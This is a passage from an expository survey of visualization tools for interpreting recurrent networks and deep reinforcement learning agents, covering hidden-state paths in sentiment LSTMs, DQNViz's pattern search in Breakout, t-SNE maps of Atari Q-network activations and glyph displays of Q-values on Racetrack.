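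Their main example is an LSTM with 100 units that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 85% accuracy. Each point represents a hidden state and is pink where the expected prediction is negative, blue where it is positive and grey in between. The states of 100 reviews formed a band that changed gradually from pink to blue. When the user selects a review, the program connects its states with lines and colours each word of the text by the expected prediction at that point. A bar chart shows the distance between successive states, calculated from all 100 units. If the user sets a threshold on this chart, the program prints the words with larger jumps along the path.

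One correctly classified positive review begins in the neutral region. "Powerful" is the first word that clearly turns the prediction positive. After that, "wonderfully", "strong" and "fascinating" cause particularly large jumps, and no later word suggests a negative review. The path of another positive review swings between the pink and blue regions because the review contains many negative words. It settles in the blue region only near the end.

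The paths can also expose questionable behaviour. In one review that the model eventually classified as negative, the expected prediction became highly positive at the name of the actress Kristy Swanson. Garcia and colleagues consider this an undesired bias because nothing earlier in the sentence was favourable. One review cannot establish how general the effect is, but a user could test this by substituting other names and rerunning the model. Another review was negative but ended by praising a different film. The prediction turned positive in the second half, and after the closing words, "academy award winner", it had no chance to change back.

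### Why the states form a band

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues had already tested an explanation for this kind of band. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and two other types of recurrent network on three sets of reviews, including IMDB and Yelp. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the hidden states, whereas the states of an untrained network were spread over many more directions.

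The researchers then searched for states that the network would leave almost unchanged if it received no input. They did this by minimizing

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N} \lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2,$$

where $F$ is the network's update function and $N$ the number of units. They found about 500 such states for each network, and these lay approximately along a line that was aligned with the output weights. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words barely moved it. The position on the line is therefore a running total of the evidence so far.

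A total is useful only if it lasts until the end of the review. Near the line, the effect of a word shrinks at each step by a constant factor that depends on the direction. If the factor is 0.999, about 84% of the effect remains after 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review. If it is 0.5, about a thousandth remains after ten words. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest direction had a memory of about 1,000 words and the next two of about 100, while effects along most others faded quickly.

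This may also explain the two clusters that RNNVis found in its Yelp model. If the state mainly moves along one line, each unit either rises or falls as the review becomes more positive, so two clusters are enough.

### What a large jump means

A large jump shows that a word changed the stored state considerably, given the words before it. It does not show that the prediction changed. In the IMDB model, the output is computed from a score $w \cdot h + b$, so a jump changes the score by

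$$w \cdot \Delta h = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the jump and the output weights. Suppose a network has two units and output weights (2, 0). A jump of (0, 1) has length 1 and leaves the score unchanged, while a jump of (0.3, 0) is less than a third as long and raises the score by 0.6.

Even a jump in the right direction may have little visible effect, because the model converts the score into a probability. Raising the score from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 5 to 6 only increases it from 99.3% to 99.8%. This may be why "powerful" turns the prediction positive, while the larger jumps at "wonderfully" and "fascinating" have less effect because the prediction is already positive.

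Jumps that don't affect the current prediction can still change how the network responds to the next word. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that "not" and "extremely" push the state away from the line, which changes the effect of later words until the state drifts back over five to ten steps. These movements did not appear in a projection onto the two main directions of variation. The researchers found them only by looking for words that changed the network's sensitivity to later input. A user who looks only for changes in the expected prediction could therefore overlook "not", even though it reverses the effect of the next word.

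The length of a line in the drawing is also an unreliable measure of a jump's size, because t-SNE distorts distances. In one of Garcia and colleagues' examples, a pink line looks like a large jump, but the bar chart shows that a blue line elsewhere on the path represents a larger one.

### Texts with more than two classes

With two classes, one line is enough to store the evidence. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes a general pattern from earlier research, in which the stable states for $N$ classes form a simplex with $N - 1$ dimensions. This is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. Five classes need four dimensions, so no flat drawing can show their arrangement faithfully.

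Garcia and colleagues studied a model that sorts Reuters news articles into five topics. A single colour can show which topic is most likely but not how close the others are, so they added a heatmap with a row for each topic and a column for each word. In the heatmap for one article about company earnings, no topic stands out until the 15th word, and the prediction is correct and stable after the 20th. For another earnings article, all five topics remain almost equally likely throughout, and the final prediction is wrong.

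The model was 93% accurate overall, but it assigned most articles about grain and crude oil to foreign exchange. Colouring the points by true topic instead of predicted topic shows that many states in the foreign-exchange region belong to articles about these two commodities. A path that ends there is therefore a less reliable sign of the true topic than colouring by predicted topic suggests.

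## How DQNViz follows a deep Q-network through training

A user of LSTMVis can feed a network the same text at every stage of training and compare the results, but a deep Q-network partly determines its own input because each move changes the next screen. In Breakout, a badly trained network soon loses the ball and never reaches the later screens that a well-trained one sees. A tool that explains how a deep Q-network trains therefore has to show how the agent played as well as what the network computed.

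Wang and colleagues published DQNViz in September 2018 to do both for Atari games, with Breakout as the main example. Gou, Yang and Zhang (2019) described the same system in *Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Implementing Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application for the payment company Visa. The patent, granted in 2023, describes the experiments step by step.

### Four levels of detail

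The Breakout agent trained for 200 epochs. Each epoch had 250,000 training steps and 25,000 test steps, in which the network's weights stayed fixed and 5% of the moves were random. DQNViz logs eight items at every test step: the action, the reward, the screen, the number of lives left, whether the episode ended, whether the action was random, the predicted Q-value and the target value for it. Four views display this data at different levels:

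| Level | Data on display | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training run | Average reward, number of games, mean Q-value, loss, pattern counts, and shares of each action and reward, by epoch | Is the agent improving, and which epochs break the trend? |
| One epoch | Shares of each action and reward, in total and for each episode | How do the episodes differ? |
| One episode | Paddle position over time, with actions, rewards, random moves and lost lives | How did the agent move, and what happened before a reward? |
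| One segment of an episode | Responses of the network's filters to the screens | Which parts of the screen do the filters respond to? |

The views are linked, so pointing at an epoch in the top-level charts opens that epoch in the next view.

At the episode level, the trajectory view draws each episode as a curve of the paddle's distance from the right edge over time. The program estimates this distance by counting moves from the starting position, which is about five moves from the left edge and three from the right. The curve's colour shows the action, because a flat stretch at the left edge could mean that the agent is staying, firing or still pushing against the wall. Bars in the background mark random moves and rewards, and clicking on the curve plays a video of the game at that point.

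The logs cover 5 million test steps over 200 epochs, and the screens alone would take about 35 gigabytes at one byte per pixel. DQNViz therefore stores the initial screen once and then only the pixels that differ from it. The displays leave out the 50 million training steps, so a user can see how the network played at each stage but not the experience it learned from, in which at least 10% of the moves were random.

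### Searching strings of moves and rewards

An episode can last thousands of steps, so DQNViz also searches for patterns automatically. It writes the actions as a string of digits, with 0 for stay, 1 for fire, 2 for right and 3 for left. A second string contains the reward at each step, which is 0, 1, 4 or 7 points. The user can then search either string with a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. In this notation, `0*` means any number of zeros, including none, `0+` means at least one zero, and `{5,}` means at least five repetitions. Wang and colleagues defined patterns such as these:

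| Pattern | String | Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | Actions | `0{30,}` | The agent stays for at least 30 steps |
| Hesitating | Actions | `(20*30*){5,}` | The agent moves right and then left at least five times, possibly with pauses |
| Digging | Rewards | `10+10+40+40+70+7` | The ball hits the bottom, middle and top rows twice each, in that order |
| Bouncing | Rewards | `(70+){5,}` | The ball hits the top two rows at least five times in a row |

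Suppose an agent makes the 21 moves `100333300232032323023`, starting three moves from the right edge. The string has two parts:

| Part | Moves left | Moves right | Distance from right edge | Hesitating pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `100333300` | 4 | 0 | from 3 to 7 | No match |
| `232032323023` | 5 | 5 | from 7 to 7 | Match |

In the first part, the agent fires the ball, waits, moves four steps to the left and waits again. In the second, it makes ten moves and ends where it began. The expression divides this part into `23`, `203`, `23`, `230` and `23`, which is exactly five repetitions. A pie chart of all 21 actions would show nine moves to the left and five to the right, but not that ten of these moves cancelled out.

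The match depends heavily on how the user writes the expression. One of the action strings on Wang and colleagues' slides contains a long run of `33223322`, in which the paddle repeatedly goes two steps left and two steps right. The hesitating expression misses this run because it allows only one step in each direction before the paddle turns. The wider expression `(2[02]*3[03]*){5,}`, which allows any number of steps each way, would find it, but would also match an agent that crosses the whole screen and comes back five times to catch the ball. The action strings don't record where the ball is, so even a correct match cannot establish that the movement was pointless, since small corrections under a falling ball could produce the same digits.

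The reward patterns have similar weaknesses. The digging expression does not match the slides' example reward string, `100000004000000400000700`, because the string has only one hit on the bottom rows and one on the top rows. A looser expression in the patent, `10+40+40+70+`, does match it. The digits do not show which column of bricks the ball hit. Late in a game, when many of the lower bricks are gone, the ball could produce this sequence without digging a tunnel, so the user has to check the video.

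Before writing an expression, the user needs some idea of which patterns exist. DQNViz cuts the episodes into segments of 100 steps, about 250 segments per epoch, and compares the paddle's positions in every pair of segments. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of a sequence to find the best alignment, so the same movement counts as similar even if the agent makes it slightly later or more slowly. A clustering algorithm then merges similar segments step by step into a tree, and selecting a branch highlights its segments in the trajectory view. Once the user has defined a pattern in one epoch, the program can count it in all the others and plot the counts over training.

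### From missed balls to tunnels

Over the 200 epochs, the average reward per episode rose and the number of games per epoch fell, because an agent that keeps the ball in play longer needs fewer games to fill each epoch's 25,000 steps. A growing share of the rewards came from the middle and top rows, and the bouncing pattern became more frequent. The shares of the four actions never stabilized. In epoch 120, two episodes had similar distributions of rewards but different mixes of actions, so the mix of actions is a poor indicator of how well the agent plays.

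In epoch 37, the distribution of rewards worsened, interrupting the agent's progress, and the trajectory view showed it repeatedly hesitating or staying in place. The distribution improved again in epoch 38. An average over several epochs could have hidden this lapse.

In epoch 120, the trajectory view also showed the agent digging a tunnel at the side of the wall. Once the tunnel was open, the ball bounced between the top of the screen and the upper bricks, which earn 7 points each. The paddle was mostly at the left edge during such periods. The predicted Q-value rose while the agent dug and started to fall when the bouncing began. The patent attributes the rise to the approaching high rewards and the fall to the shrinking number of bricks left to hit.

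The video clearly shows this sequence of behaviour, but not how the network produces it. An agent that tended to return the ball at the same angle would also hit the same column repeatedly until it broke through. The rising Q-value is better evidence that the network responds to the tunnel's progress, although the network could be responding to something else that changes at the same time, such as the ball's path.

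### What the filters respond to

In the segment view, users examine the network itself, which has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position of its input, and it responds most strongly where the input matches its weights.

To show what a filter responds to, DQNViz computes a saliency map, an image that marks the input pixels to which some value in a network is most sensitive. The value can be an output, such as the Q-value of an action, but here it is the response of one filter. Let $a_k(s)$ be the response of filter $k$ to state $s$, which consists of four consecutive screens. The program first finds the state in the segment with the strongest response and then measures how much each pixel $p$ affects that response:

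$$s_k^* = \arg\max_{s} a_k(s), \qquad M_k(p) = \left.\frac{\partial a_k(s)}{\partial s_p}\right|_{s = s_k^*}.$$

DQNViz calculates the map by guided backpropagation, which discards negative influences as it works back from the filter to the screen. This makes the map cleaner, but it is no longer the exact gradient in the formula.

Each segment yields 160 maps, one per filter. A row of bars shows how many pixels each map marks, and lines connect the bars of the same filter in different segments. A projection by principal component analysis places filters with similar maps close together. When the user selects filters, the program highlights every pixel marked in their maps on an average of the segment's screens.

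In the tunnel-digging segment from epoch 120, one cluster of filters responded to the bricks in the left corner and another to those in the right corner. The researchers compared this segment with one from the same epoch in which the paddle moved far to the left and then to the right. One filter in the third layer followed the ball in both segments. A filter in the second layer responded to the tunnel in the digging segment but to the ball in the other, so a label that a user gives a filter after viewing one segment may be wrong for the next.

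The researchers also ran the second segment through the network's weights from epochs 1 and 10. The screens were the same, so any difference in the maps had to come from the weights. The early maps marked more pixels but missed parts of the ball's path. By epoch 120, the combined maps traced the whole path, and the irrelevant border at the top of the screen had faded in them. The patent suggests that the early agent missed the ball because it did not fully detect it.

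The traced path shows that some filter responds to the ball at each place along it, but not that the network follows or predicts a trajectory. The network receives only four screens at a time, so it never has the whole path as input. The path appears because the display combines maps from many filters, each of which can respond most strongly at a different moment.

The maps also show only how the filters respond. Like a hidden unit in LSTMVis, a filter can respond strongly without affecting the output, so testing whether it matters for a move requires an intervention. *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) later introduced a system for agents with recurrent memory that lets users perturb the internal cells.

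### Choosing when to move at random

The trajectory view showed that random moves could help or hurt the agent. Some ended a long hesitation, while others pushed the paddle the wrong way as it moved to catch the ball, making the agent lose a life. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to limit random moves to situations where the agent was stuck.

First, they tested whether a trained agent needed random moves by setting the random rate to zero for 25,000 steps. The agent played well for about 1,080 steps and scored 374 points before it lost a life. It then chose "stay" for roughly 15,000 steps without firing a new ball, and the game eventually crashed. Without random moves, the agent's choice depends only on the last four screens. Once these stop changing, the Q-values stop changing too, and the agent keeps repeating the same action.

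The researchers then wrote a pattern detection algorithm that makes a random move only if the last 20 steps brought no reward and the agent kept repeating one action or a sequence of up to seven actions. This ended many short repetitions, sometimes only after several attempts, because a random move can turn out to be another "stay". But the agent got trapped in a longer loop of about 50 steps, in which the paddle kept returning the ball along the same path and the ball never hit a brick. Shortening the window to 10 steps did not help. The final version checks the last 100 steps for sequences of up to 50 steps that occur twice. Fifty steps is roughly the longest time the ball takes to travel from the paddle to the bricks and back.

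Wang and colleagues compared this version with two fixed random rates and averaged the results over ten runs of 25,000 steps:

| Method | Games | Total reward | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% random moves | 16.6 | 4,198.6 | 1,269.4 |
| Pattern detection | 11.4 | 4,899.2 | 503.0 |
| 2% random moves | 9.9 | 3,780.8 | 492.1 |

Pattern detection earned about 17% more than the 5% rate with 60% fewer random moves. It also earned about 30% more than the 2% rate with almost the same number of random moves, so the timing of the moves mattered as well as their number. Lowering the fixed rate from 5% to 2% raised the score per game from about 250 points to about 380 but reduced the total, probably because the agent spent more of its time stuck in loops. The number of games per epoch also falls when the agent is stuck, so a drop in that number isn't always a sign of progress.

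These results come from test steps with a network that had already finished training. They show that the algorithm improves a trained agent's play, but not that it speeds up training or produces a better network. The researchers also adjusted the window and the sequence length after watching this agent play this game, and the table omits the variation between the ten runs.

The patent also proposes using patterns during training itself. A standard deep Q-network draws its training examples from the replay memory with equal probability. The proposed method would group them into clusters of similar segments and draw from cluster $i$ with probability

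$$P_i = \frac{\bar r_i}{\sum_j \bar r_j},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average reward per action in the cluster. If three clusters have average rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the network would learn from the third six times as often as from the first. A cluster with no rewards would have a probability of zero, so the network might never learn from the moves that lead up to a lost ball. Another version uses the average difference between the predicted Q-value and its target instead of the reward, which would favour examples that the network predicts badly, including losses. The patent gives no measured results for either version.

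### Continuous actions in ReLVis

DQNViz depends on a small set of separate actions. Breakout has four, so one digit is enough to represent the action at each step, and the paddle moves along a single line, so one curve can show its position. The patent also applies the system to Pong, which has six actions and a reward of 1 or −1 for each point won or lost. According to the patent, useful movement patterns may be difficult to extract in games with complicated scenes, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

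Many control tasks have no discrete actions. A motor, for instance, can apply any force within a range. Rounding the force to a few digits would therefore lose information, and a regular expression would have to match many slightly different versions of the same movement. Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues (2019) criticized DQNViz for specializing in one environment with a small set of discrete actions, and designed *ReLVis* for continuous control.

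ReLVis summarizes an episode by the states the agent passes through instead of its actions. At each step, the state is a vector of measurements, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. The program projects these vectors onto two dimensions and connects them in order to make a small line drawing that Saldanha and colleagues call a squiggle. If the behaviour repeats, as in walking, the program estimates the length of one cycle and draws only a slice of that length from the middle of the episode. It uses the same projection for different training runs so their squiggles can be compared. One view arranges the squiggles by episode number and reward, and another places episodes with similar behaviour close together.

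ReLVis can also compare training runs with different settings, while DQNViz follows one run. In one task, an agent has to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The squiggles and videos showed that it first learned to reach the top with two swings and later with one. In another, a car has to climb a steep hill by first backing up a neighbouring hill to gain momentum. Agents rewarded only at the goal learned to do this, while those rewarded for their height were less consistent and mostly drove straight at the hill. Total reward could not have been used to compare the two groups, because they earned their rewards under different rules.

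The hardest task was making a two-legged robot with 24 state measurements and four motors walk. The robot learned to walk, but many episodes still failed late in training. Saldanha and colleagues suggest that a lower learning rate might help, though they do not report testing this.

A squiggle reduces the robot's 24 dimensions to two, so different movements can look alike, and users can't interpret its shape until they watch the video. ReLVis also records nothing from inside the network. It extends the behavioural part of DQNViz to more tasks but has no counterpart to the segment view. The amount of data remains a problem, since 15 training runs of the walking robot produced almost 3.8 million observations.

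### How UNIPO explains the training algorithm

DQNViz and ReLVis help users find out what a particular agent has learned. *UNIPO* (Cho, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) is instead a tool for teaching how reinforcement learning algorithms update a language model. It covers five algorithms for fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. The user starts with an overview of a training run, selects a step to see the model's responses, and then clicks a token to see the formula for its contribution to the update, filled in with the actual values.

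One example uses GRPO, an algorithm that generates several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. At step 242 of a run on mathematics problems, every response to one prompt gave the correct answer, 17, and received a reward of 1. GRPO multiplies each token's term by an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the rest of its group. Because all the rewards were equal, the advantage was zero, and the model learned nothing from this prompt. The update at that step came from other prompts, for which the responses varied in quality.

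A display of the agent's behaviour would show only that it answered correctly, not that these answers had no effect on training. However, UNIPO does not search for strategies across many responses or examine what the model's internal units respond to. Cho and colleagues illustrate its use with two hypothetical scenarios, in which a lecturer explains GRPO and a researcher chooses between two algorithms. Because the scenarios are hypothetical, they do not measure how much users learn from it.

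## Q-values and internal activations of trained Q-networks

DQNViz tracks an agent throughout training and shows what individual filters respond to. Other tools start from a trained network and show its Q-values or the activations used to compute them.

The usual deep Q-network for Atari games has a last hidden layer of 512 units, and each Q-value is a weighted sum of their activations. The screen can therefore affect the choice of move only through these units. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) projects their activations onto a two-dimensional map.

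### A map of 120,000 game states

Zahavy and colleagues let trained agents play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and recorded the activations for 120,000 states of each game. They reduced each state's activations from 512 to 50 components by principal component analysis, then used t-SNE to produce a map in which each point is one state. The user can colour the points by the network's value estimate or by features that the researchers programmed for each game, such as the position of the ball. Clicking a point shows the game screen with a saliency map, and the user can step through the episode with buttons. A three-dimensional version draws an arrow from each state to the next.

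In Breakout, three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was open, and every path out of them passed through a single point on the map. The value estimate rose as the tunnel deepened and was highest when it opened. Zahavy and colleagues describe this as a skill with a clear start and end. Colouring the points by time showed that when few bricks remained, the agent kept returning to the same states because the ball bounced along a fixed path without hitting any of them.

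In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, collects divers and must surface before the oxygen runs out. The agent scored about 5,000 points, far below human experts. Its states formed clusters by oxygen level and by whether a diver was on board. The value estimates varied with the oxygen level and the number of enemies, but did not rise when a diver was available or on board. The agent never collected more than two divers, although the large reward requires six. One saliency map showed that the network was sensitive to a diver's pixels, yet the agent shot at the diver.

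On the Pacman map, the states with a visible bonus box formed their own cluster, and the network gave them lower values. The lower values were an effect of the training rules, which counted every positive reward as 1, even though a box is worth 100 points and an ordinary brick 1 point.

Zahavy and colleagues also found wrong value estimates at the start of games, where the algorithm fills the missing earlier frames with zeros. Saliency maps showed that the estimates were sensitive to the score display. This could explain why Breakout agents reached only about 450 of the 896 possible points, since the second screen of bricks differs from the first only in the score. They suggested testing this by training an agent without the score pixels.

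### How much the hand-made features matter

t-SNE positions the points without using the programmed features, but the interpretation depends on them. Someone who coloured the Seaquest map only by the submarine's position would not discover that divers had no effect on the value. Zahavy and colleagues call the features very powerful and name the manual work as their drawback, because each game needs its own program to extract them.

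A feature that separates the clusters may also be a proxy for another feature. In Breakout, the number of missing bricks grows with time, so colouring the points by either one produces similar patterns, and neither pattern proves that the network counts bricks.

A small navigation task shows how much depends on the way states are represented. An agent has to fetch a ball in a maze and return. On a map of positions, the routes to and from the ball overlap, so clusters mix the two. The researchers separated them by mirroring all states in which the agent already has the ball:

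$$\phi(x, y) = \begin{cases} (x, y) & \text{before reaching the ball} \\ (2L - x,\, y) & \text{after reaching it} \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the width of the maze. If $L$ is 10, the cell (3, 4) stays in place on the way out and moves to (17, 4) on the way back. Here the researchers knew which distinction mattered. They claim that a deep Q-network learns such distinctions by itself, but their evidence comes from maps that they interpreted with hand-made features.

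### Grouping the states automatically

Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, describe the manual inspection as tedious and replace it with automatic clustering. Their program uses three numbers per state, the two map coordinates and the value estimate, and assigns a state to the cluster whose centre is closest to the state and its neighbours in time:

$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{k=-w}^{w} \lVert x_{t+k} - \mu_i \rVert^2,$$

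where $\mu_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$ and $w$ is the number of neighbours on each side. Suppose two centres lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and three successive states lie at 2, 6 and 1. Ordinary clustering would assign the middle state to the second centre, because 6 is closer to 10. With $w = 1$, the sum is 4 + 36 + 1 = 41 for the first centre and 64 + 16 + 81 = 161 for the second, so the state joins its neighbours in the first cluster.

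The program then counts the transitions between clusters and draws them as a graph on top of the map. In the Breakout graph, one of the 20 clusters had a single main exit and corresponded to digging the left tunnel. Most clusters led to only a few others, which Ben Zrihem and colleagues take as a sign that each cluster covers a distinct stage of play. However, their procedure makes this result more likely, because the time window keeps successive states together and the researchers chose the version with the most predictable transitions out of 160 iterations. Zahavy and colleagues later compared the chosen model with 10,000 models that had random clusters, and none scored better, but random clusters are a weak baseline.

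Zahavy and colleagues also used the clusters to detect games that were going badly. Their program raises an alarm when an agent's transitions resemble those of low-scoring games more than those of high-scoring ones. Test games without an alarm had a higher average score than all test games, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The transitions therefore contain some information about performance. The gain comes from excluding weak games, so it does not show that a human who took over would have saved them.

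Maps of this kind are hard to compare across agents. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that t-SNE embeds one agent's representation, and that it is unclear how to build a map for comparing separate training runs. A task with its own natural map avoids this problem.

### Three glyphs for a driving task

In 2022, Groß, Klauck and colleagues displayed Q-values directly on such a map in *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*. In Racetrack, a car must cross a grid to reach a goal without hitting a wall. A state consists of the car's position and velocity. At each step, the agent either accelerates by one unit in one of eight directions or keeps its velocity. The road is slippery, so an acceleration sometimes fails.

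The system draws a glyph (a small symbol whose shape and colour encode numbers) for every state the user selects. The Chosen Action glyph is a raindrop that points in the direction of the acceleration with the highest Q-value. If the best action is to keep the velocity, the glyph is a black circle. This glyph gives a quick overview but does not show how close the other actions' Q-values were to the highest.

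The Directional Aggregation glyph is also a raindrop, but it combines all nine Q-values into one direction:

$$d = \frac{1}{9} \sum_{i=1}^{9} \omega_i a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the acceleration of action $i$, such as (1, 0) for right, and $\omega_i$ is its Q-value after rescaling to the range from −1 to 1. A negative value pushes the glyph away from that action's direction. If all nine actions have the same value, the accelerations cancel out and the glyph is a black circle, whether the network predicts a certain crash or a certain success. It is also a black circle if left and right are equally good ways around an obstacle and the other values are zero. Keeping the velocity has an acceleration of (0, 0), so its Q-value never affects this glyph.

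The Q-Glyph shows all nine values separately. Eight spikes around a circle represent the accelerations, and a ring in the middle represents keeping the velocity. Spikes point outwards for positive values and inwards for negative ones. Colour also shows the value, and a grid pattern marks the chosen action.

### Predictions below the lowest possible reward

Rewards in this task lie between −100 and 100, and Groß and colleagues state that true Q-values must lie in the same range. The networks' predictions did not. Some were slightly above 100, and others were below −1,500. The system therefore offers two ways to rescale a Q-value $q_i$:

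$$\omega_i = \max\left(-1,\, \min\left(1,\, \frac{q_i}{100}\right)\right) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \omega_i = \frac{q_i}{q_{\max}}.$$

The first formula clamps the values to the range of the rewards. The second uses the full range of predictions, where $q_{\max}$ is the largest absolute Q-value in all the policies on display. If that is 1,500, the results are as follows:

| Predicted Q-value | Clamped range | Full range |
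|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.060 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.033 |
| −100 | −1.00 | −0.067 |
| −150 | −1.00 | −0.100 |
| −1,500 | −1.00 | −1.000 |

On the clamped scale, actions valued at −150 and −1,500 look the same. This makes little difference to a user who only wants to know which actions the agent avoids, but a user checking the network can't tell whether a prediction is at least 50 or at least 1,400 below any possible outcome. If a car is about to hit a wall and all nine values are below −100, the nine parts of the glyph look equally bad. The grid pattern still marks the chosen action, but the user can't see how the other eight rank.

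The full range shows where predictions are far outside the possible values. This is likely in states that the agent seldom encountered in training, such as high speed beside a wall, which can appear because the display covers every position and velocity the user selects. But the full range also makes ordinary decisions almost invisible, because the difference between 90 and 50 shrinks from 0.4 to less than 0.03. The scale also depends on which policies the user loads, so adding one policy with extreme predictions makes the glyphs of all the others fade.

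Extreme values distort the aggregated direction too. Suppose a network predicts −1,500 for accelerating right, 90 for accelerating up and 0 for every other action. On the full range, the glyph points almost exactly left, although the agent will accelerate up. On the clamped range, it points up and to the left.

### Comparing policies in a stack

Groß and colleagues can stack the glyphs of several policies above each cell because every policy uses the same grid. The layers can show stages of training, runs with different random seeds, or different discount factors.

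The researchers compared two policies for driving a car through a maze, one from the end of training and one saved after 70% of the episodes. At several positions near the bottom, the earlier policy drove a stationary car towards the goal, while the final one left it standing. Without random moves, the car would stay there forever, like the stuck Breakout agent. The Q-Glyphs showed that the Q-values differed only slightly, but enough to change which action ranked first. The researchers concluded that the earlier policy was better. Their display covered only stationary cars, so a full comparison would also need the other velocities or test drives.

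Discount factors $\gamma$ below 0.95 or above 0.99 led to poor behaviour in most of the maze. At 0.65, the agent reached the goal only from the first two columns. Both 0.95 and 0.99 looked good in the overview. The researchers then examined two positions in a dead end. The chosen action led out, but the Q-Glyphs showed hardly any difference between the other accelerations. The researchers settled on 0.99.

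Such differences need care, because the discount factor changes what a Q-value measures. If the only reward is 100 at the goal, a state $k$ steps away is worth $100\gamma^k$, and one extra step costs $100\gamma^k(1-\gamma)$:

| Steps to the goal | Value at γ = 0.65 | Cost of a detour | Value at γ = 0.95 | Cost of a detour | Value at γ = 0.99 | Cost of a detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.6 | 4.06 | 77.4 | 3.87 | 95.1 | 0.95 |
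| 20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 35.8 | 1.79 | 81.8 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 36.6 | 0.37 |

With a discount factor of 0.65, a goal 20 steps away adds almost nothing to the Q-values, so small errors in the network can outweigh the difference between a good and a bad move. In a perfect network, the gap in Q-value between good and bad moves would be larger with a factor of 0.95 than with 0.99 at 20 steps from the goal, but smaller at 100 steps. A brighter glyph or a wider gap in one layer of the stack therefore doesn't mean that the policy is better.

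The random seed also affected how agents behaved. On a map with several goals, one agent drove to the goal in the upper left even when others were closer. An agent with a different seed generally headed for the nearest goal but stood still at some positions.

### Why the whole state space fits for Racetrack but not for Atari

The maze has 606 free cells and 121 possible velocities per cell (−5 to 5 in each direction), so one policy has 73,326 states. The system computed the Q-values of ten policies for all these states in 3.2 seconds. Drawing them is harder, because even if the maze filled a full HD screen, each glyph of a single policy would have only about 28 pixels. Users therefore normally select a few velocities or a part of the track. Smaller tasks fit easily on a screen. For example, *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a teaching tool that shows coloured Q-values and arrows for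 every cell of a 5 × 5 grid.

An Atari network takes four images of 84 by 84 pixels in 256 shades of grey as input, so the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits. Only a tiny fraction of them can occur in a game, but nobody has a list of those, and no two coordinates would arrange them meaningfully. Zahavy and colleagues therefore map a sample of the states that the agent visited. The map cannot show what the agent would do in situations it never reached, whereas the Racetrack display can include states that a car would never get into.

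### A prediction is not a measured return

The Q-values in all these displays are predicted returns. Measuring the actual return requires running the agent and adding up its discounted rewards. If a car receives nothing for two steps and 100 on the third, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, its return is 0.99² × 100 = 98.01. A network that predicted 120 overestimated the return by about 22. On a slippery road the return varies between runs, so a fair comparison needs the average of many runs.

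Q-learning tends to make predictions too high because the training target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, calculate the effect for $m$ actions that are all equally good. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the highest estimate is too high on average by

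$$\epsilon\, \frac{m - 1}{m + 1}.$$

If nine actions are each worth 50 and the estimates are off by up to 10, the highest estimate averages 58. Training then passes this overestimate on to earlier states. Van Hasselt and colleagues found overestimation in all 49 Atari games they tested. Their Double DQN uses one network to choose the action in the target and another to evaluate it, which reduces the overestimation but does not remove it. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared Double DQN's predictions with the returns it achieved and found overestimation in 56 of 57 games.

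A tool can support this check by plotting both quantities over an episode. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) does this for two Atari agents, neither of which is a deep Q-network. The curves matched well for most of the episode, but the predictions were too high at the end.

If all the Q-values in a state are too high by the same amount, the agent still chooses the same action. A display of Q-values can therefore exaggerate how well a game will go and still be right about the next move. Q-values can also predict the outcome well but rank the actions badly. *Digi-Q* (2025) describes a value network for agents that operate mobile devices. One version of the network gave nearly the same Q-value to every action in a state, a fault that colouring a map by state value would not expose. *Digi-Q* instead displays each action's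 advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state, and compares it with human judgements of whether the action was a step towards completing the task.

### Filtering states by their Q-value

*Visual Analysis of Deep Q-network* (Seng, Zhang and Shi, 2021) combines a map of activations with a record of play. The system takes 10,000 states from the replay memory near the end of training, projects their activations with t-SNE and colours the points by Q-value. Users can filter the points by range, so they don't need to program features for each game, but someone still has to look at the screens and describe what they have in common.

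In Breakout, Seng and colleagues found the following stages:

| Q-value | Typical states |
|---|---|
| 14 or more | The agent has just opened a tunnel and the ball is above the bricks |
| 8 to 14 | The tunnel has been open for some time and some of the top bricks are gone |
| 5 to 8 | Many lower bricks are gone, but the ball has not entered a tunnel |
| 2 to 5 | Early play |
| below 2 | Few bricks remain, or the agent has just lost a ball |

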